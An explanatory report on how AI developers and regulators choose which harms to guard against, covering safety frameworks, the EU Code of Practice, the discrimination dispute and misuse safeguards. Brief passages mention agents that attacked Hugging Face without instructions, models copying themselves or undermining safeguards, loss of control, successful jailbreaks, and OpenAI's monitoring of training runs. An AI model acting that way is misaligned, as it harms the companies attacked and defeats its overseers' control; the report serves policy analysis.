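A company needs a baseline to judge how much danger a model adds. A fixed baseline is the world at a set date. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy used 2023 as its baseline when assessing a model before safeguards. A marginal baseline is what people can already get today, including other companies' AI models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all used some version of this baseline in mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

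A marginal baseline moves each time somebody releases a more capable model. Suppose that 1% of beginners who try to make a certain toxin succeed with existing tools, and that companies may release any model that raises this rate by no more than 2 percentage points. Five companies then release models one after another, each of which raises it by 1.9 points. (The numbers are invented.)

| Release | Success rate afterwards | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the start |
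|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Second | 4.8% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Third | 6.7% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Fourth | 8.6% | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Fifth | 10.5% | 1.9 points | 9.5 points |

All five companies followed the rule under a marginal baseline, yet beginners now succeed more than ten times as often. The Forum calls this gradual rise "risk creep". Only the first company could have released its model under a fixed baseline. A single careless company can also cause risk creep by releasing a dangerous model, which then becomes part of every other company's baseline.

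There are still decent arguments for the marginal approach. If a free model already gives the same dangerous help, a second company prevents little harm by withholding its own model, and chemists and security researchers lose the benefits. A baseline fixed at one date also ignores changes in danger that are unrelated to AI. A company that is alone in keeping an old standard may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards. These arguments are strongest when the existing help is as good and as easy to get, but a company in a hurry has an incentive to assume that it is.

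Several companies mix the two approaches. OpenAI uses a fixed date for its biological capability threshold, but it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly disclose the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, with a promise to argue for regulation in such a case. The requirement not to increase overall risk should in principle stop risk creep, but a company that assesses small changes one at a time may find each of them harmless.

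### How large a catastrophe has to be

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

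OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, though it counts only deaths. Other organizations set much higher thresholds. The UK's National Risk Register defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in economic damage, and the Frontier Model Forum also uses tens of billions, in dollars. Most company frameworks use words such as "severe" instead of a number. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently from the new one, so a risk could count as catastrophic under one and not the other.

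Even California's comparatively low threshold leaves out most of the harm that people now complain about. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, the total would exceed 50, but the deaths wouldn't count together because they would be separate incidents. The same applies if thousands of unconnected fraudsters used a voice-cloning tool to steal a total of $2 billion. Biased hiring decisions and sexual deepfakes don't fit the definition at all, however many people they affect. Other laws may cover these harms, but a company can comply with SB 53 without a plan for any of them.

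The numbers matter because SB 53 also turns company promises into legal duties. According to Stelling and colleagues, a large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though it remains unclear what would count as one. As a side effect, a company takes less legal risk by promising something vague.

### Which risks each company includes

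The table shows which domains METR lists for seven of the twelve frameworks, as they stood in December 2025. A "no" means METR lists no such domain, but the company may still address the harm elsewhere.

| Company | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that automates AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation | Unlawful discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
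| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Malware | No | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI is marked "partly" because METR lists only AI self-improvement for OpenAI, while Stelling and colleagues note that it also tracks specific autonomy risks, such as a model copying itself or undermining its safeguards.

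Several of these companies changed their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version in February. By June, Meta had added provisions on loss of control, and Google DeepMind and xAI had also published updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document applies parts of it to legal requirements.

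The new OpenAI document covers four domains: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It now includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones. OpenAI argues that a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, special equipment and fissile material, none of which a chatbot can supply. It also says nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

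### The split over persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk under its original framework but dropped the category in April 2025. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that year.

OpenAI currently says that influence campaigns and similar risks are best handled by monitoring after release rather than by testing a model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because one persuasive paragraph about an election is ordinary political speech, and the harm comes when someone posts thousands of them under false names. Testing single answers would miss the fake accounts, but a company monitoring its own service might notice them.

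But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, which may be too late if the election is days away. Monitoring also requires the model to run on the company's own computers. Once people can download a model, its developer can no longer see what they do with it, so testing before release is one of the developer's few chances to prevent misuse. NVIDIA, which publishes models for others to download, lists persuasion and manipulation among its risks.

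Law has since narrowed the gap. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice, and OpenAI's 2026 document, which it also wrote for that code, includes it. But the commitment is weak. OpenAI sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It has therefore not defined the point at which manipulation would delay a release.

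### Why Cohere and NVIDIA look at particular uses

Cohere's list is unusual. It covers harms that a business customer might plausibly run into: malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. It explicitly excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act or copy themselves autonomously. Cohere argues that research on how likely these are to cause real harm is still immature and often doesn't clearly explain how the harm would come about.

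Cohere and the Forum disagree about credibility, the third part of the Forum's test. Cohere wants better evidence before it acts, while the Forum includes some unlikely scenarios because the damage would be so great. Cohere's position has been harder to defend since the summer of 2026, because the Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can attack an outside company without instructions to do so, though it didn't show that such an attack would kill anyone.

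NVIDIA covers weapons and cyberattacks as well as large-scale unlawful discrimination. It assigns risks according to a model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it works. That approach suits a supplier whose models go into very different products. For example, a model that sorts loan applications can discriminate at scale even if it can't help anyone make a chemical weapon. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and someone planning a serious attack won't use a model as intended.

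### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dates from 2023. Another problem was that much of it concerns the release of a model, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

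OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first rules. Automated monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

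In late September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI used the old thresholds to assess Astra.

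### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for this work. Each framework got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises.

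Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in use.

Overall, the companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, where ten of the twelve were below 22%. No company got more than 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, outsiders can't tell whether a threshold is strict or lenient. None scored above 10% for searching for kinds of risk not already on its list. Measures against loss of control were mostly research plans. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

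These percentages measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document will score worse than one that ignores a detailed document. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests) despite committing to share evaluation results. After Grok 4 exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, the company also removed specific capability thresholds from the final version. The scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42.

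The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses more evidence in its July 2026 index, which draws on public documents and a company survey. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts each give a grade per area, choosing their own weights, and the Institute averages the grades.

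| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 frameworks | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |

Of the other companies in the index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The two assessments rank the companies in almost the same order, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both divide a good framework into the same four parts. They differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI credited Meta for more explicit commitments and marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording, but the one-point difference is too small to mean much.

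### Weaker promises to pause

METR counted eight of the twelve frameworks as setting conditions for halting a model's development in December 2025. Under Meta's framework, the company would stop if a model reached the critical level and nobody could reduce the risk. By the following summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as a model approached a danger threshold. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

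Some of the companies made their promises depend on what competitors do. Their reasoning, which resembles the case for a marginal baseline, is that if one careful developer stops and the others continue, one of them will still build the dangerous model, perhaps with worse safeguards. Google had written in an earlier framework that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

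Competition is the main reason a company would want to break a promise to pause, so a promise that lapses when a competitor moves ahead ends just when it would have made a difference. It also lets every company use another as its excuse. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each expressed support for being able to slow down or pause. But their proposals would take effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first, and the proposals include no criteria for starting or ending a pause.

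The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's decisions about Astra. That August, without waiting for anyone else, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, by which time it had new security requirements in place. The company says the security work caused great cost and delay, so a framework can still slow a developer down. However, OpenAI knew what it had to fix and could expect to finish within weeks. Stopping would be much harder for a company that had no idea how to make its model safe.

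## How public rules choose harms, and the dispute over discrimination

A company that writes its own safety framework can leave out almost any harm. It has less freedom in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

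Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build products on a model.

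Lawyers could read that definition to cover many harms or very few. The EU left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336 responses. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final rules on systemic risk. Developers choose whether to sign the Code. Following it helps them show that they comply with the Act, but is not conclusive proof.

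### Four fixed risks and a search for others

Every developer that signs must assess four risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes an attack or accident easier to bring about, or more damaging.
2. Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
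4. Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must also search for other systemic risks. They first list candidates of five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They take account of past incidents, experience with similar models and information from the AI Office. The Code also gives examples that developers "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, animal welfare ("non-human welfare" in the Code) and concentration of power.

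The developer then examines each candidate. Three characteristics are "essential", and they come straight from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale along the value chain. Six more are "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use the model.
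- It can happen faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks or a chain reaction.
- The damage is very hard or impossible to undo.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs or how much weight each one carries. For example, a developer might consider whether its model could damage public mental health. The risk grows with the number of users. It may also grow with capability, because a chatbot that remembers months of conversation could be harder to give up than one that keeps no memory of past conversations. But people also became attached to much simpler chatbots, so one developer could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and take it off the list, while another with the same evidence could keep it.

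If the developer excludes a harm during its search for risks, the Code's later steps don't apply to that harm. For each risk that it identifies, the developer has to write scenarios, run tests and judge whether the risk is acceptable. If any risk isn't, the developer has to add safeguards and reassess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most of the model tests and normally requires outside evaluators to run tests as well.

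The Code is also more open to uncertain future risks than NIST's list for generative AI, which included only risks with some evidence behind them. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific evidence is no reason to ignore a serious danger. They want developers to consider where trends in research and adoption are heading. That helps explain why loss of control is on the fixed list, but not why discrimination, for which there is plenty of evidence, is missing from it.

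### Where each draft placed discrimination

Discrimination was on the main list for the first two drafts.

| Version | Date | Risks on the main list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 6 | On the main list, in last place |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 5 | On the main list |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 4 | In an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration" |
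| Final Code | July 2025 | 4 | Among the examples that developers "will draw upon" |

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists six risks in the first draft: cyber offences, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, complained that bias came last, that the drafters had treated it narrowly, and that the list left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content. The drafters had not settled how to treat sexually abusive content, and a survey on the draft, the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked how the list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

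The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) cut the main list to five risks by moving automated AI research under loss of human oversight. It kept discrimination and added a definition, which covered tendencies in a model that cause illegal discrimination on a large scale, either because many organisations use the model for important automated decisions or because companies build its bias into their own products. The definition excluded deliberate misuse. The draft moved sexual images to a secondary list of risks to consider.

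The drafters said they had chosen the five risks partly by considering whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a developer could assess it by examining the model. So in December 2024 they evidently thought discrimination fit these criteria reasonably well. They had warned that everything was provisional, but the wording of the Act did not change over the next three months.

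The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved discrimination to the appendix, along with privacy and sexual images. A developer now had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk, and if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The move also made it optional for developers to define measurable levels of danger for discrimination. They had to define such levels only for the four remaining risks, including at least one level for each risk that they would treat as unacceptable.

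The drafters said they removed these risks to keep the main list focused on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They added that some of the removed risks were serious but that other parts of the AI Act, or other EU laws, dealt with them better.

The final Code partly reverses the change. Developers have to consider discrimination when they compile their candidate risks. Samwald and colleagues also list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, as the earlier drafts did, and add a new source: capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights. But the three essential characteristics still apply, so a developer can put discrimination on its list, observe that weaker models discriminate too, and take it off. The developer has to report its process to the AI Office, which could challenge that reasoning.

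### New capability or sheer scale

A week after the third draft appeared, CDT criticized the change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the drafters read the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" too narrowly. In their reading, a risk counts only if it results from something that the most advanced models can do and others can't. CDT thinks that scale can also make a risk systemic. An ordinary bias that may have existed in older models reaches further when thousands of companies build on the same model, because it ends up in thousands of products.

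On the wording alone, the drafters have the stronger case. The Act mentions reach as one reason a risk's impact might be significant. It separately requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a bias that every small model shares seems to fail that condition. If reach alone were enough, the condition would add very little.

CDT's best evidence from the text is Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models may pose. A recital can't override the law's main provisions, but courts use recitals to interpret them, and it would be strange for legislators to give an example that their own definition excludes. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, CDT's European office and others, cites another letter in which people who had negotiated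 the Act, evidently including several of those legislators, objected to the third draft. Their view is useful evidence of what they intended, although a negotiator's later account of a law has less authority than its text.

CDT also argues that discrimination can grow with capability. It cites research in which larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. Discrimination would then have one of the Code's contributing characteristics. The research covers one dialect and an earlier generation of models, so the result may not hold for a model released in 2026. But a developer can't know without testing, and under the final Code it can decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk before running any such tests.

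The rules on testing and reporting also don't match. CDT points out that the Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report a serious case of discrimination after it happens, even if the developer did not have to test for discrimination beforehand.

### Do other laws fit better?

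The drafters named four laws that could deal with the risks they had removed from the main list: the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT found gaps in each.

The AI Act treats a general model differently from a system, which is a product that someone builds with a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to systems, and hiring programs are among the high-risk systems with strict duties. But many systems fall outside the high-risk categories, and even the maker of a high-risk system only has to address risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. CDT argues that this excludes bias inside a model that another company built. The separate duty to assess a system's effects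 on fundamental rights applies only to public authorities and some private organisations.

A company that builds on someone else's model may also have too little information to find the problem. Under the third draft, developers had to record what they did to detect bias in their data, but did not have to show those records to companies building on the model.

The remaining laws are poorly suited to addressing discrimination. The GDPR protects personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model. The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and does not require them to assess fundamental rights.

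For hiring, the drafters' reply still holds up fairly well. A firm that sells a screening program can compare its results for men and women without seeing inside the underlying model. If it finds a gap, it can change how the program uses the model, switch to another model or withdraw the product. CDT therefore goes too far in claiming that the high-risk rules won't capture a risk that comes from the model. But the arrangement is wasteful, because if 300 firms build on one biased model, each has to find and correct the same fault, when the developer might have corrected it once.

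The reply is much weaker for uses that the Act doesn't list as high-risk. Suppose a general chatbot advises people who write in a working-class dialect to ask for a lower salary. This could cost them as much as a biased hiring decision, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply because the chatbot wasn't sold as a hiring system. The developer is the only company in a position to notice the pattern.

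*Civil society's urgent warning* makes a similar case for model-level testing and cites the MLCommons hazard list as proof that developers can do it. The list is good evidence for child sexual abuse material but poor evidence for discrimination, where it covers only hateful text. Testing a general model for unfair decisions is harder because the tester has to guess what companies will use it for. The second draft had nonetheless treated such testing as feasible.

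The letter also disputes the argument in the drafters' explanatory notes that compliance would be easier if the Code followed safety frameworks many companies already used. Companies designed those frameworks to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, so they mostly leave out discrimination, and a public rule that copies their list of harms will usually leave it out too. The organisations behind the letter suspected that the drafters were under pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign, but they offered no evidence.

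Like human rights groups, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was dissatisfied with the main list, and it had objected since the first draft. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, the company welcomed a plan for regular updates because it would let developers focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

### Ranking harms by their effect on people

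A company can also choose which harms to address by asking how badly each would hurt the people affected. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* takes this approach for companies that supply, build or use AI. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a business might be involved in, dealing with it and reporting the results.

The company ranks each possible harm by its likelihood and its severity. Severity has three parts:

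- Scale is how grave the harm is. The OECD's examples include a system that determines the length of prison sentences, and explicit images of someone that another person generates for sexual harassment and blackmail.
- Scope is how far the harm reaches. In one example, biased recommendations from a welfare system lead a government to cancel thousands of families' benefits.
- Irremediability is how far it's impossible to put things right afterwards, as when a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves.

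"Scale" is a confusing label because a harm to a single person can have a large scale in this sense, which is also the main difference from the other tests. Large numbers of victims make a harm more severe but aren't required.

The OECD gives no formula for combining these factors. If one harm is unlikely but very severe and another is likely but milder, the company has to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. It should consult the people affected and explain its priorities publicly. Once it has dealt with the worst harms, it moves on to the next worst, so no harm is permanently excluded.

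A company's duties depend on how it is involved in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop it and repair the damage. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence over the others involved. If a harm is linked to its products only through another business, the company is mainly expected to use its influence.

An OECD scenario illustrates when a seller contributes to harm caused by its customer. A company sells software that monitors workers' messages and behaviour. The buyer, which reportedly has a record of illegal union-busting, uses it to identify and dismiss workers who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because it designed a product likely to be abused, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with that history. In a second version, a university gets the same software for a productivity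 study and secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed in this case, because it had no reason to expect abuse from the stated purpose or the customer.

The OECD's guidance is voluntary and calls due diligence "a standard of improvement" rather than of perfection, so companies are not expected to fix everything at once. That is realistic for a developer whose model has thousands of business customers, but it gives outsiders no fixed threshold for judging that a company has done too little. The EU Code is much narrower, but a developer that signs it and skips a cyber assessment has plainly broken its commitment.

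### Three harms under three tests

The tests can give different answers about the same model. Suppose a developer has built an advanced model that produces text and images, and is considering three ways the model could hurt people. The model could coach a beginner through making a biological weapon. A software firm could use it in a hiring tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. A pupil could use it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate.

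The table applies the OECD's test, the EU Code and the Frontier Model Forum's four-part test for extreme risks. None of the three organisations has published this comparison, so the answers involve some judgement.

| Harm | Frontier Model Forum | EU Code | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Included | Always assessed | High priority: extremely grave, many victims, irreversible, but unlikely |
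| Biased hiring tool | Left out, mainly because it is slow and partly reversible | Considered, but the developer can drop it | High priority: likely, and may affect thousands |
| Fake nude of a classmate | Left out because each picture harms one person | Considered, but the developer can drop it | High priority: grave for the victim, likely and hard to undo |

The biological weapon meets all three tests, although the Forum would first ask whether the model adds anything to what a beginner could already find. The tests give different results for the other two harms, for a different reason in each case.

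The fake nude comes much closer than the hiring tool to passing the Forum's test. The route to harm is credible, since people already do this. The picture can spread through a school in minutes, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. It may also pass on marginal risk if compared with ordinary photo editing, but not if compared with apps that already do the same job. It fails on size, because each case would be a small, separate event even if the same thing happened to a thousand pupils in a thousand schools.

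Under the EU Code, the same obstacle could keep both harms off a developer's list of risks. Neither is obviously specific to the most advanced models, since much simpler software has ranked job applicants unfairly and small image models can produce fake nudes. Hiring bias is more likely to stay on the list. A single bias could spread through many firms' products, and the developer might find that so many firms chose its model because of its unusual abilities. For fake nudes, a developer could reasonably say that the risk would be the same without its model. Even if it kept the risk on its list, people who make such pictures could use a small model that the systemic-risk rules don't cover.

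The OECD's guidance puts both harms near the top. It lists programs that sort CVs among the uses that may be high-risk, and its example of a grave harm is very similar to the classmate's case. But it doesn't rank one above the other. The hiring tool affects more people, while the picture does more harm to its victim and is harder to undo. A developer with only one team to spare would have to choose between them and defend its choice.

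The developer's involvement also differs between the two cases. The firm that sells the hiring tool and the employer that uses it are closer to the harm than the developer. But by the logic of the OECD's workplace scenario, the developer would probably be contributing to the harm if it knew about the bias and sold the model for hiring anyway. In the fake nude case, the developer would be contributing if it released an image generator without reasonable safeguards against this well-known kind of abuse.

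These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because the tests serve different purposes. The Forum's test identifies dangers that might justify holding back a model, and a developer can block nude pictures of real people without delaying a release. But if a company or regulator treats the short list for release decisions as the full list of harms a developer has to prevent, it leaves the harms from the hiring tool and the fake nude to others, and for a general-purpose model there may be no one else to prevent them.

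### Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The dispute over the Code is part of a wider argument about priorities. In September 2026, Domino and Weedon argued that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out attention to harms AI is already causing. This can be true only if something is in short supply, whether public concern, money, skilled staff or lawmakers' time. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the question for the others.

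The best evidence on public concern suggests the opposite. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried people were about various risks.

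Reading the alarming headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as biased decisions stayed high. This is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. Across the experiments, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a convenient result afterwards.

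The experiments measured attitudes shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they can't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage. They also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A survey participant can be very worried about both bioweapons and biased hiring, but a government institute with 100 researchers can't assign all of them to both. Officials may also follow experts, companies and other governments more closely than they follow public opinion. Public concern could therefore stay the same while money and legal attention moved from one harm to another.

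Changes in public bodies' work are better evidence about that kind of trade-off. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, its plans included tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a new team, run jointly with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), to study criminal misuse.

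The government chose security and crime over fairness and speech, rather than future catastrophe over present harms. The institute is best known for work on extreme risks, but its new remit dropped bias while giving more prominence to fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. British discrimination law stayed in force, but people lost a public body with the skills and access to look for bias in some models before release, when a developer can still correct it fairly cheaply.

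Other cases are equally unclear. The White House told NIST to cut parts of its framework, citing free speech rather than catastrophic risk. In the EU, the drafters removed discrimination from the main list but kept weapons and cyberattacks. They attributed this to the wording of the Act and the existence of other laws, and never said that they lacked room for a fifth risk. Still, each extra risk takes a developer weeks to test, which gives companies a reason to want a short list, so some competition between harms is plausible.

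To test the crowding-out claim properly, researchers would have to follow the same companies and agencies for several years and check whether work on discrimination shrank as work on catastrophic risks grew. Spending on both could rise. A single rule can also cover both, as the second draft of the EU Code did by putting biological weapons and illegal discrimination on the same main list.

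## How companies try to stop malicious use

The EU AI Act covers only reasonably foreseeable misuse. It doesn't require a developer to stop everyone who wants to do harm with its model, which would be impossible. Under *Article 3*, foreseeable misuse can result from human behaviour or from "interaction with other systems". The provider defines the system's intended purpose, and therefore what counts as misuse, in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

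A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants should expect some employers to use the same scores to decide which employees to fire, because doing so is easy and tempting. It doesn't have to plan for a gang that steals the program and rebuilds it to pick targets for blackmail. But some deliberate crimes are foreseeable. Fraudsters have cloned voices so often that the maker of a voice-cloning tool should expect some people to use it for fraud.

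For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires providers to assess the risks from foreseeable misuse and reduce them to an acceptable level. According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, their measures must reflect the state of the art. A provider may therefore have met its duty even if a criminal gets past its good safeguards, but it could be in breach for having no safeguards even before anyone is hurt.

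Some lawyers find the term too vague to plan around. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists it among concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers. For example, it is unclear whose foresight counts, since an experienced fraud investigator expects misuse that would surprise a software engineer. Published reports of misuse probably raise the standard over time, because a developer can't easily call a scam unforeseeable after a competitor has described it.

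The term matters most in the rules for high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. Developers' own safeguards are the main defences against people using chatbots for ordinary fraud and hacking.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to find a weakness in a shipping company's email server and write a program that exploits it. He says the company hired him to test its security. Many people do this work for a living, but a thief would also claim that he was hired to do it.

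Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in a system without the owner's permission, but allows it with permission. When a user asks a chatbot for help with this, whether they are breaking the rule depends on a contract with the owner that the chatbot has no access to.

Long before the user typed anything, the developer had also chosen the model's training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. It may have left out material on attacking computers so that the model would know less about the subject. A refusal may end a casual attempt, but the model can judge a request only from the conversation, and jailbreaks sometimes work, as they did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

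Companies also use classifiers, separate programs that automatically check requests and answers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocks requests for things like ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, on its most capable models. Riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make go through the company's Cyber Verification Program, which gives accepted applicants looser safeguards. The company runs a similar programme for the life sciences.

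Developers also monitor accounts over time. A question about an email server is little evidence of malicious intent, but if the same account asks for a ransom note the next day, the two requests together are strong evidence. Anthropic may then warn the user, slow down or limit the account, or close it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators also try to identify who was behind the activity and use what they learn to strengthen its defences.

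Finally, developers pass information to other companies and sometimes to the authorities. They also receive tips. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had closed a group of accounts running romance, investment and gambling scams, very probably from the Cambodian town of Poipet. The first lead came from WhatsApp, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese news report.

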